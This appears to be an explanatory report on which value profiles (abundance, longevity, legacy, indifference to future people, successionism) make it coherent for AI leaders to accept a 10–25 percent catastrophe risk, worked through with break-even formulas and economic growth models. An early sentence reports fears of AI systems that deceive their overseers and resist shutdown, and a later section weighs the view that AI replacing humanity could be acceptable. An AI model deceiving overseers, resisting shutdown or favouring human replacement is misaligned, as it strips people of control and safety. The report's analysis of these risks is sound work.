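# Values that would make it coherent to accept a 10 to 25 percent risk of AI catastrophe

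## The risks AI leaders have stated and the question they raise

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence. Anthropic makes the model Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. They are working toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. Some of the people who run these companies or lead their research have said publicly that the technology may end in catastrophe. They usually put the probability between 10 and 25 percent, and they have continued to build it.

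Catastrophe here means human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes fears of people using AI to design biological weapons, of autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and, worst of all, of AI that improves AI faster than humans can follow. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and nobody has yet solved it for superintelligence. People in the field also estimate p(doom), the probability of doom, but they don't always agree on what doom means. Each stated risk, the probability of catastrophe that a person has given in public, therefore needs to be read in context.

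### What each number covers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known figure in October 2023 on the Logan Bartlett Show, a technology podcast. He put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. The quotation appears in *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of dated quotations by the advocacy group ControlAI. Extinction or a permanent global dictatorship would fit that description. A terrible war from which people recovered after a century arguably would too, though it would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here. The press soon dropped the ambiguity. IBTimes UK, for example, reported that Amodei saw up to a 25 percent chance of AI "destroying the world".

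In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom), which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He did not say that "really, really badly" meant the destruction of humanity. His two figures also add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a middling future. He was probably dividing the possibilities into two broad groups, so the 25 percent is best read as a rough estimate.

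Musk's estimate is a little lower and more loosely worded. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that in October 2024, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad", which could mean almost anything. He was much more explicit about the outcome, but gave no number, when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI could "solve all the diseases and make everyone prosperous, or it could kill us all" (OKDiario, *Elon Musk takes his AI warning to court*, 2026). Because the percentage and the mention of extinction come from different occasions, neither statement supports the claim that Musk gives a 20 percent chance that everyone dies.

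Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has given the clearest figure. On 8 September 2026, in a public reply to a colleague who had just resigned, he wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the exchange. Hubinger specified an unambiguous outcome and a deadline, and Amodei and Musk gave neither. However, he stated only a lower bound, so his actual estimate could be 11 percent or 60 percent. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, added that developers believe AI could cause "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is close to the definition of catastrophe above, but he gave no probability. Fortune (2026) reported that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said in August 2026 that the odds of extinction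 are "not zero", also without giving a figure.

Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the wording of a risk matters. In 2023 Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" over the same span. He therefore considered the broad outcome more than twice as likely as mass death, which is itself short of extinction. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies a book against building superintelligence, reproduces both estimates.

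Suppose, purely for illustration, that Amodei's 25 percent divides in the same proportion. Then

$$25\% \times \frac{20}{46} \approx 11\%$$

of it would be the chance that most people die, and the rest would be futures in which people survive and have lost something they can never get back. There is no evidence that Amodei would split it this way. But 11 percent and 25 percent call for noticeably different values in anyone who accepts them, and a reader who takes "really badly" to mean "everyone dies" will end up imagining a more extreme person than the quotation requires.

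Christiano's figures also differ from Hubinger's in that they are conditional on somebody building the powerful system. Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years whether or not superintelligence arrives, so it already includes his guess about how likely that is. If he put that chance at 50 percent, and nearly all of the danger came from superintelligence, then an overall risk of more than 10 percent would mean a risk of more than 20 percent if superintelligence arrives. Someone deciding whether to build the system needs the conditional number, which may be much higher than the one in the headlines.

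### The controversy of September 2026

For nearly three years, these figures circulated mainly among people who already followed AI. That changed when Jacob Coxon, the colleague Hubinger was replying to, resigned and posted a warning on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026).

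Others had resigned with much the same message, but far fewer people noticed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about a million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. He thinks Coxon's warning spread further partly because Americans had meanwhile turned against AI data centers and were already hostile to the industry. He also cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to revise anyone's 10 percent estimate in either direction.

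Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In a poll by Blue Rose Research dated 9 September, 64 percent of about 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026) reports this result in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but notes that critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. Amodei published an essay calling for companies and governments to pace the most advanced work, and told CBS, "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Two months later, on 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Amodei said at the exchange that the company would "pace the training and deployment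 of AI systems" (*The making of Anthropic*), which means it would keep building them, but more slowly.

Many people suspected that the warning was a sales pitch, since calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that it is powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His departure is decent evidence of his own sincerity but weaker evidence of the executives', since they stayed and their shares gained a lot of value. The best testimony about the executives' sincerity is second-hand. Coxon wrote that they soften their language for the press and express fear in private, and Marks wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. If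 both are right, the executives' public risk estimates are more likely too low than too high.

None of this settles whether AI leaders believe the risks they have stated. Their conduct is puzzling only on the assumption that they do. If Amodei and Musk privately thought the risk was one in a million, their conduct would need no unusual explanation.

### Values and beliefs

When the argument in Musk's lawsuit turned to human extinction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's attorney it was ironic that the client, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact space", according to TechRadar. Axios makes a similar point by saying that hardly anyone would board a plane whose maker gave it a one in ten chance of disaster. If a person sincerely expects a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and if building advanced AI adds to that chance, what must the person value for building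 it to make sense?

People can agree about the odds and effects of a risky choice and still decide differently because they value different things. For example, two patients have the same illness, which will not kill them but keeps them in pain and mostly indoors. A surgeon offers each of them an operation that cures 90 percent of patients and kills the other 10 percent, and both believe the surgeon. One accepts because decades more of the same life hold little appeal. The other has small children and would rather have painful years with them than take a 10 percent chance of dying now.

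Another patient also has small children, but his doctor expects the illness to be fatal within a year. He may well choose surgery. His belief about what happens without the operation differs from that of the parent who refused, and this is enough to explain his choice, so we can't conclude that he cares less about his children.

For AI, the equivalent of life without the operation is the status quo path, which is what happens if nobody builds advanced AI. It includes ordinary ageing, death and the other risks that people already face. A value profile describes what someone cares about and how much, separately from what they believe will happen. A choice is coherent if it follows from the person's own probabilities and values, but a coherent choice can still be unreasonable or seriously wrong. Unlike the patient, who risks only his own life, a company that builds AI risks everyone's.

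People who build AI can also explain their choice by their beliefs, most commonly the belief that others will build it anyway. Suppose an executive expects a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if her company closes and 19 percent if it keeps building, because she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals. She would truthfully report a risk of about 20 percent, and she would keep building even if she cared only about preventing extinction. Her decision is compatible with almost any values because she believes it reduces the danger. Anthropic, as Huamani notes, has long made a similar claim, presenting itself as more safety-minded than its main competitors.

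Beliefs of this kind may be true, but they may also be convenient. Coxon told Axios that people inside the industry sometimes have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helps them justify pushing ahead. Stated risks also tend to hide such beliefs. The quotations page at If Anyone Builds It criticizes the use of a single p(doom) because it does not distinguish people who think the world cannot prevent the catastrophe from those who think it could but won't. Two people with these different views could give the same number and disagree completely about what their own company's withdrawal would achieve.

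To isolate the role of values, this report holds beliefs fixed. It assumes that the stated risk is accurate, that the risk comes from building AI, and that if the person doesn't build it, the status quo continues and no rival company steps in. This setup is artificial, and probably few executives would accept it as a description of their situation. But it rules out the answer "it would have happened without me", so whatever makes the choice coherent has to come from what the person cares about. Five value profiles might make the choice coherent.

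- Someone may prize abundance, the wealth and freedom from want that advanced AI could bring, so highly that a large chance of it outweighs a smaller chance of losing everything.
- Someone may want longer life for people now living, nearly all of whom will die of ageing or disease on the status quo path unless medicine advances much faster than it has so far.
- Someone may have low concern for future generations, so that extinction counts as the deaths of the people alive at the time and the loss of everyone who would have come later counts for little or nothing.
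- Someone may care about personal legacy, which takes in being the one who brought superintelligence about, being remembered for it, and simply being there to witness it.
- Someone may accept that AI could replace humanity, or even welcome it, a view known as successionism; Musk testified in 2026 that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist", and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports the testimony.

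These profiles can combine. Low concern for future generations makes catastrophe seem less bad but gives no reason to build AI, so it must be paired with a value that does, such as a desire for abundance or longer life. Successionism differs from the rest because a person who holds it may not consider the disappearance of humanity a catastrophe. The profiles also differ in their break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building AI are equally good. For some profiles, that risk may be below 10 percent.

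## When accepting a risk of catastrophe is coherent

Finding a profile's break-even risk means weighing a likely gain against a less likely loss, and the standard method for doing this is expected utility. A person assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number reflecting how much they value it. For each option, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The option with the highest total is the coherent choice for that person.

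In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if they were doing this sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the formal versions. Completeness means that the person either prefers one of any two prospects or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee still prefers tea if a coin toss might replace either drink with water. Continuity means that, for any three prospects ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

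Continuity matters most here because it guarantees that a break-even risk exists. Anyone who ranks successful superintelligence above the status quo path, and the status quo path above extinction, must be willing to gamble on superintelligence if the chance of extinction is small enough. Refusing any chance of extinction, whatever the benefit, would rule out even crossing a street. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that crossing a street carries some minuscule chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914.

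### The break-even rule

Let S be the value of success, Q the value of the status quo path, C the value of catastrophe, and p the probability that building advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Building succeeds with probability 1 − p, so it is coherent if

$$(1-p)S + pC > Q$$

Multiplying out the left side gives S − p(S − C) > Q. Since success is better than catastrophe, S − C is positive, and dividing by it gives

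$$p < \frac{S-Q}{S-C}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk. Its numerator is the value that success would add to the status quo, and its denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares changing their scale to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit. We can therefore set C to 0 and Q to 1, though the 0 doesn't mean that catastrophe doesn't matter. The break-even risk is then 1 − 1/S. Accepting a 10 percent risk requires an S above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and accepting a 25 percent risk requires an S above 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

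An S of 1.33 means that, by the person's own values, the gain in going from the status quo to success is a third as large as the loss in going from the status quo to catastrophe. It does not mean that people would be a third richer. Valuing success this highly is not outlandish. Someone who sets S at 1.5 can accept any risk below 33 percent, which includes every figure that Amodei and Musk have given.

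The required value of success is even lower for Amodei if only 11 points of his 25 percent are mass death, as in the illustration based on Christiano's estimates. If mass death has a value of 0 and the other 14 points are futures half as good as the status quo, success has to be worth only 1.24 times as much as the status quo.

The same rule can also be very strict. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, five minutes is about one four-millionth of their remaining time, so the break-even risk is about one in four million, and the driver's offer is about 40,000 times riskier than that. Whether accepting a 10 percent risk is coherent therefore depends almost entirely on how much the person expects to gain from success and how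 good they think life would be without it.

### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the greatest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 0.02. By the break-even rule, a parameter of 0.02 puts S at 1.02, so he would value all those answers, including the true theory of quantum gravity and an explanation of consciousness, at about a fiftieth of what he thinks humanity would lose in a catastrophe.

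Aaronson's definition covers only risk accepted in exchange for knowledge. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest probability of AI wiping out humanity that a person would accept in exchange for benefits of any kind. The broader sense is more useful for comparing value profiles, but it makes it easy to misread Aaronson's 2 percent as the risk he would accept for all of AI's benefits. A person might accept 2 percent for knowledge alone and much more for knowledge and cures for every disease.

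A Faust parameter is also different from a forecast. Some readers took the 2 percent as Aaronson's estimate of the danger, and he corrected them in a follow-up post. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he then also gave about 2 percent as his estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central role in saving humanity, and favored going ahead "with extreme caution". The figures from Amodei and Musk are forecasts. Under the assumptions made here, if Amodei is coherent, his Faust parameter is at least 25 percent, but he has never stated one.

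Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. At 10 percent it would take seven releases, and at 25 percent three. So p in the break-even rule has to be the total risk over the whole course of development.

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, uses the same arithmetic to argue against ever accepting such a risk. If the gamble is reasonable once, it will be reasonable again, and a species that keeps taking it will eventually lose. A commenter replied that successful superintelligence might make the world safe enough that nobody has to gamble again, which would answer the argument if true. But S has to include any dangers that come after success, so a person who expects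 success to lead only to a series of further 10 percent gambles should set S much lower.

### How values change the break-even risk

A desire for abundance raises S. How much depends on what extra wealth is worth to people who already have plenty, which is the main issue in economist Charles Jones's model of AI growth and extinction.

A desire for longer life also raises S, but much of its effect comes from lowering Q. A person who regards the ordinary deaths of everyone now alive as a disaster will see a smaller gap between the status quo and catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a break-even risk of 97 percent this way, assuming a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. His inequality is the break-even rule with value measured in years of life, since 1 − 40/1,400 is about 0.97.

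Q can also be low because of what someone believes. Aaronson wrote that even before AI he gave far more than a 2 percent chance to an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or ecological collapse. The LessWrong commenter thought the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AI was vanishingly small for the foreseeable future. If Aaronson is right, refusing to build AI also carries a substantial risk, and the extra risk from building it is smaller than p.

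People who care little about future generations count fewer of the losses from a catastrophe. Suppose success would double the value of life for people now living, from 1 to 2, but raise the total for everyone born later only from 99 to 100, because later generations would have lived well anyway. If everyone counts, success is worth 102 and the status quo 100, so the break-even risk is about 2 percent. If only people now living count, success is worth 2 and the status quo 1, so the break-even risk is 50 percent. However, excluding future people also excludes their gains. If success would double the value of every life, present and future, the break-even risk is 50 percent whether or not future people count.

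Personal legacy adds a payoff that goes to the builder alone. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as idiosyncratic reasons for wanting AI sooner. Suppose a builder thinks success would leave the world no better than it is, so that S is 1, but he would gain an extra 0.12 from being the one who achieved it. His break-even risk is 0.12/1.12, or nearly 11 percent. If he instead gains the 0.12 just from witnessing the event, he gets it even when the event kills him, and his break-even risk is 12 percent. Both results require him to care rather little about other people. The 1 on this scale stands for everything he thinks a catastrophe would destroy, so if he gives much weight to eight billion other lives, his own glory can hardly be worth 12 percent of it.

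Successionism, the view that it could be good for AI to replace humanity, raises C, the value a person assigns to catastrophe. Someone who values the status quo at 1, success at 1.1 and extinction at 0 has a break-even risk of 9 percent. If they instead expected catastrophe to mean replacement by AI, and thought that half as good as the status quo, their break-even risk would be 17 percent. A person who thinks replacement by AI is just as good as the status quo can coherently accept any probability of it.

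### Waiting as a third option

The only alternative to building considered so far is never building, but a builder could also wait until the risk is lower. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) summarizes the standard economic theory of irreversible investments, in which waiting becomes more valuable as the possible mistakes become worse. By that theory, waiting should be especially valuable here, because few mistakes could be worse or harder to reverse than human extinction.

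Keep C at 0, and suppose that waiting would reduce the risk from p to p′. It would also reduce the value of success from S to S′, because the benefits come later and some people miss them. Building now beats waiting only if

$$(1-p)S > (1-p')S', \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{S'}{S} < \frac{1-p}{1-p'}$$

If waiting would cut the risk from 25 to 10 percent, the right-hand side is 0.75/0.90, or 0.83. Building now is then coherent only for someone who thinks the delay would destroy more than a sixth of the value of success. If waiting would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, the delay would have to destroy more than about 5 percent of that value. These calculations are slightly biased toward building now, because they ignore the extra years people would have before a later catastrophe.

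Someone's values can therefore justify building AI eventually but not now. Suppose a person values success at 1.5, the status quo at 1 and catastrophe at 0. At a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, building now is worth 1.13 to them, which is better than the status quo. But if a delay would reduce the value of success by 5 percent and lower the risk to 10 percent, waiting is worth 1.28.

Making success more valuable doesn't help with this test, because only the ratio of S′ to S matters. A future a thousand times better than the present can justify almost any risk if the alternative is never having it, but it gives no special reason to hurry, since anyone who waited would still get it slightly later. A large loss from delay can justify hurrying, and the profiles differ a lot in how much they lose. People who want longer life lose something irreplaceable if they die during the wait, which is the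 central concern of Bostrom's timing model. People who want abundance for humanity lose a few years of what may be a very long period of prosperity. Someone who wants to be remembered as the builder could lose nearly everything he hoped to gain if the delay outlasts his career.

A company might reply that it will pause later, when stronger models can help with the safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for research with a later one of the same length. An early pause protects more of the development, but its findings may become less relevant as the models change. A later pause leaves the earlier stages unprotected and may itself be more dangerous, because the systems are more capable by then. If research is equally productive at any time and its findings stay useful, pausing first is best. Postponing the pause can be better only if stronger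 models make the research more productive and early findings would go out of date. Even then, it may be worse if the earlier stages are dangerous enough.

The more familiar reply is that rivals won't wait. Tan models two developers racing for a prize that the winner keeps. If either developer's system causes a catastrophe, both suffer the same harm, so that harm cancels out when a developer compares coming first with coming second. In this model the danger doesn't deter anyone from racing, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. The result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before a race has begun, find that both sides can stably hold back if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Under the assumption that no rival steps in, waiting is an option, so accepting the risk is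 coherent only under values that rank it above waiting.

### Limits on value and aversion to risk

If S has no upper limit, a large enough S can justify any risk short of certainty, which should make people suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the best-known case, Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely good afterlife makes it rational to bet on God if there is any chance that God exists. Some philosophers respond that utility must be bounded, meaning that no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount.

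A bound on S also limits the acceptable risk. If the status quo already has 90 percent of the value of the best possible future, measured from catastrophe as zero, then no benefit of AI can justify a risk above 10 percent. To accept a 25 percent risk, a person has to think the status quo falls at least a quarter short of the best possible future on that scale.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how tight such a limit can be. It models a benevolent planner with a curvature, γ, of 1.5. Curvature measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and any γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year and expects AI to raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. Even with growth that fast, the planner should build AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent, which corresponds to an S of about 1.003. A person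 with this planner's values who accepts a 10 percent risk must be hoping for benefits other than consumption.

In expected utility theory, people are cautious about gambles only because each extra dollar adds less utility. Oddly, this implies that someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. The economist Maurice Allais found another difficulty, a pair of common preferences that no set of utilities fits. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

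The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory accommodates people who make these choices. They start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, but they weight the improvement by a function r of its probability, and r can differ from the probability itself. For the decision to build AI, the condition becomes

$$C + r(1-p)(S-C) > Q$$

A cautious person might have r(x) = x², which gives a 90 percent chance of success a weight of 0.81. This person needs an S above 1.23 to accept a 10 percent risk and above 1.78 to accept a 25 percent risk, compared with 1.11 and 1.33 for an expected-utility maximizer. If S is 1.5, the cautious person's break-even risk is 18 percent and the maximizer's is 33 percent. Buchak's theory also allows for people who are drawn to risk. With r(x) = √x, an S of about 1.15 is enough to accept a 25 percent risk.

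Risk-weighted theory does not always count against building AI, because the status quo also has dangers, and a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes should give it to those too. The theory also gives up the independence condition, and critics object that its followers may abandon their own plans partway through or turn down free information. The second objection is a problem here because one of the best reasons to wait is to learn how dangerous the system is.

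### Why coherence is a thin standard

A choice can pass all these tests and still be terrible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, many philosophers use that term for the fit among a person's own attitudes. For example, someone is structurally irrational if they intend to go shopping today and believe that this requires getting on a bike now, but don't intend to get on the bike. They are irrational in this sense whether or not shopping is a good idea.

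The 18th-century philosopher David Hume gave an extreme example when he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", a line discussed in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021). Many readers take Hume to mean that a choice is rational if it best satisfies a person's desires, given their beliefs. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, argues instead that Hume did not think actions could be rational at all. On either reading, a person who would let the world end to avoid a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning.

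A standard this tolerant may not be a standard at all. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates this objection with a king from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, who commands only what people were going to do anyway, so nobody disobeys him but he has no real authority. A similar problem can arise with utilities, which some decision theorists define by a person's choices. By that definition, an executive who accepts a 25 percent risk automatically has an S above 1.33, so his S can't explain why he accepted it.

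Redescribing the outcomes can also make an inconsistent person look consistent. Defenders of expected utility often handle Allais's example by saying that winning nothing after passing up a sure million, and regretting it, is worse than simply winning nothing. That seems reasonable. But an executive who refuses a 5 percent risk of extinction from a virus laboratory and accepts 25 percent from AI could likewise insist that extinction by AI is different and better. He may mean it, as a successionist would, but if he has never said or done anything else to suggest it, he is probably making an excuse.

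Coherence rules out some choices once there is independent evidence of what a person values. Suppose an executive puts the risk at 25 percent and has always described success as a modest improvement, worth about 1.1. His break-even risk is 9 percent, so building AI anyway would be incoherent. He could remove the inconsistency without changing what he does by saying that success is really worth 1.4. That claim would be believable only if it fitted the rest of his conduct, such as how he treats other risks to the same people and whether he would still want AI built if someone else got the credit.

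## Abundance as the reason

A person with this value profile accepts the risk because success would make people vastly richer. To see how much risk wealth alone can justify, suppose that people in the rich future live no longer than they do now, and that the builder gets no special satisfaction from creating that future.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built two small models of this trade in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in final form in 2024. He suspects that the benefits and the danger go together, since an AI clever enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten everyone.

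### What a year of life is worth

Both models have to put wealth and survival on one scale. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American regulators will spend to prevent one death. A 40-year-old may have 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Jones writes this ratio as

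$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here u(c) is the utility of living for a year while consuming c, with death set at zero, and u′(c) is the utility that a little more consumption would add. For utility itself he uses a standard form,

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

or ū + log c when γ, the curvature, equals 1. The constant ū makes life better than death. When γ is above 1 it is also the ceiling, because the other term is negative and shrinks toward zero as people get richer.

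If the average American's consumption is set to 1, then at γ = 2 a v of 6 requires a ū of 7, and utility is 7 − 1/c. The average American already has a utility of 6, and greater wealth can't raise it above 7. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but each further unit requires people to become about 2.7 times richer.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it. One more year gains them g·c·u′(c) and puts δ·u(c) at risk. They should stop when the two are equal, which happens at the level of consumption c* where

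$$v(c^*)=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The size of the population drops out, because every additional person adds to the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

Suppose growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent, so g/δ is 10. People should run the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten times their yearly consumption. With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to rise about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is one in three. At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. People then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4 percent.

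If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on, whether their utility is logarithmic or more curved. The person who would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction now accepts none. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the one-in-three result mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk.

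The simple model also leaves out the growth that would happen anyway. Suppose consumption would rise by 2 percent a year without AI, and people discount the future at 2 percent a year. With log utility and a 1 percent yearly risk, they should run the AI for 10 years instead of 40, at a total risk of a little under 10 percent. At γ = 2, they should never run it.

### One gamble, taken once

Jones's second model is closer to the choice implied by the stated risks. In it, people either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it, and all the danger comes at the start. Consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. Jones discounts future years at 2 percent, half of which reflects ordinary mortality.

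With γ at 1.01, or nearly log utility, the break-even risk is 35 percent. It falls to 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3. When Jones instead assumes that AI makes consumption infinite on the first day, the break-even risk rises to 93.4 percent for near-log utility, but only to 7.1 percent at γ = 2 and 2.6 percent at γ = 3. Infinite consumption adds so little at the higher values of γ because 10 percent growth soon brings people close to the upper limit on utility. Jones says in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024) that such growth "would be just as good as a singularity".

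So for an average American with a γ of 2 or more, abundance alone does not justify even a 10 percent risk, no matter what AI does for the economy. The main way to justify a higher risk is to expect slower growth without AI. The acceptable risk rises from 7.1 percent to 9.5 percent if consumption would grow at 1 percent a year without AI, and to 14 percent if it would never grow again. *The Economics of p(doom)* mentions some reasons to expect slower growth, including ageing populations and diminishing returns to research.

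Delay in the benefits lowers the risk worth accepting. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate sharply until AI has automated nearly all the tasks that hold production back, while one superhuman skill, such as hacking, may be enough to do great damage. If the danger came now and infinite consumption came 20 years later, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would fall from 7.1 to 3.3 percent.

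### The executive's own consumption

Those figures are for an average American, and the people who run AI companies are much richer. When AI brings infinite consumption and no change in lifespan, Jones's formula for the break-even risk is

$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)\,v(c)}\times\frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)\,g_0/\rho}$$

where g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. In his example both are 2 percent, so at γ = 2 the second fraction is one half. For the average person v is 6, the first fraction is 1/7, and the break-even risk is 1/14, or 7.1 percent.

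An executive who consumes 100 times the average, about $4 million a year, has a v of 7 × 100 − 1 = 699 at γ = 2. The first fraction is 1/700 and his break-even risk is 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent. This is so low because his utility is already 6.99 out of a possible 7. If he accepted a 10 percent risk for the sake of his own consumption, he would be taking about 140 times his break-even risk.

This result depends heavily on γ. The table gives break-even risks for both people. Jones calculated the average person's risks for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3, and the other figures come from putting different values into his equations.

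| γ | Average person, 10% growth | Average person, infinite consumption | Executive, 10% growth | Executive, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 24% | 89% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 4.8% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

### What people's choices reveal about curvature

Economists estimate γ from ordinary decisions such as how much people save. Groom and Maddison's *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* (2018) put it at 1.5, using four methods and evidence that included income taxes and insurance. The confidence interval excluded 1. The British government's guidance on valuing public projects, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, cites that estimate but uses 1.0. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (June 2026), an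 independent report for the Treasury, put the likely British range at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25.

Financial behavior suggests more curvature. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish larger ones. The corrected average was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

How much people pay for safety provides another check on γ. If utility has the form Jones assumes, a 1 percent rise in an average person's consumption should raise the dollar value of a year of their life by about γ + 1/6 percent. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, report that surveys of the literature put the increase at 0.7 to 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, which would mean a γ between about 0.5 and 1.3. A γ of 2 also has the strange implication that the rich executive would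 value one year of his life at $2.8 billion (699 times $4 million).

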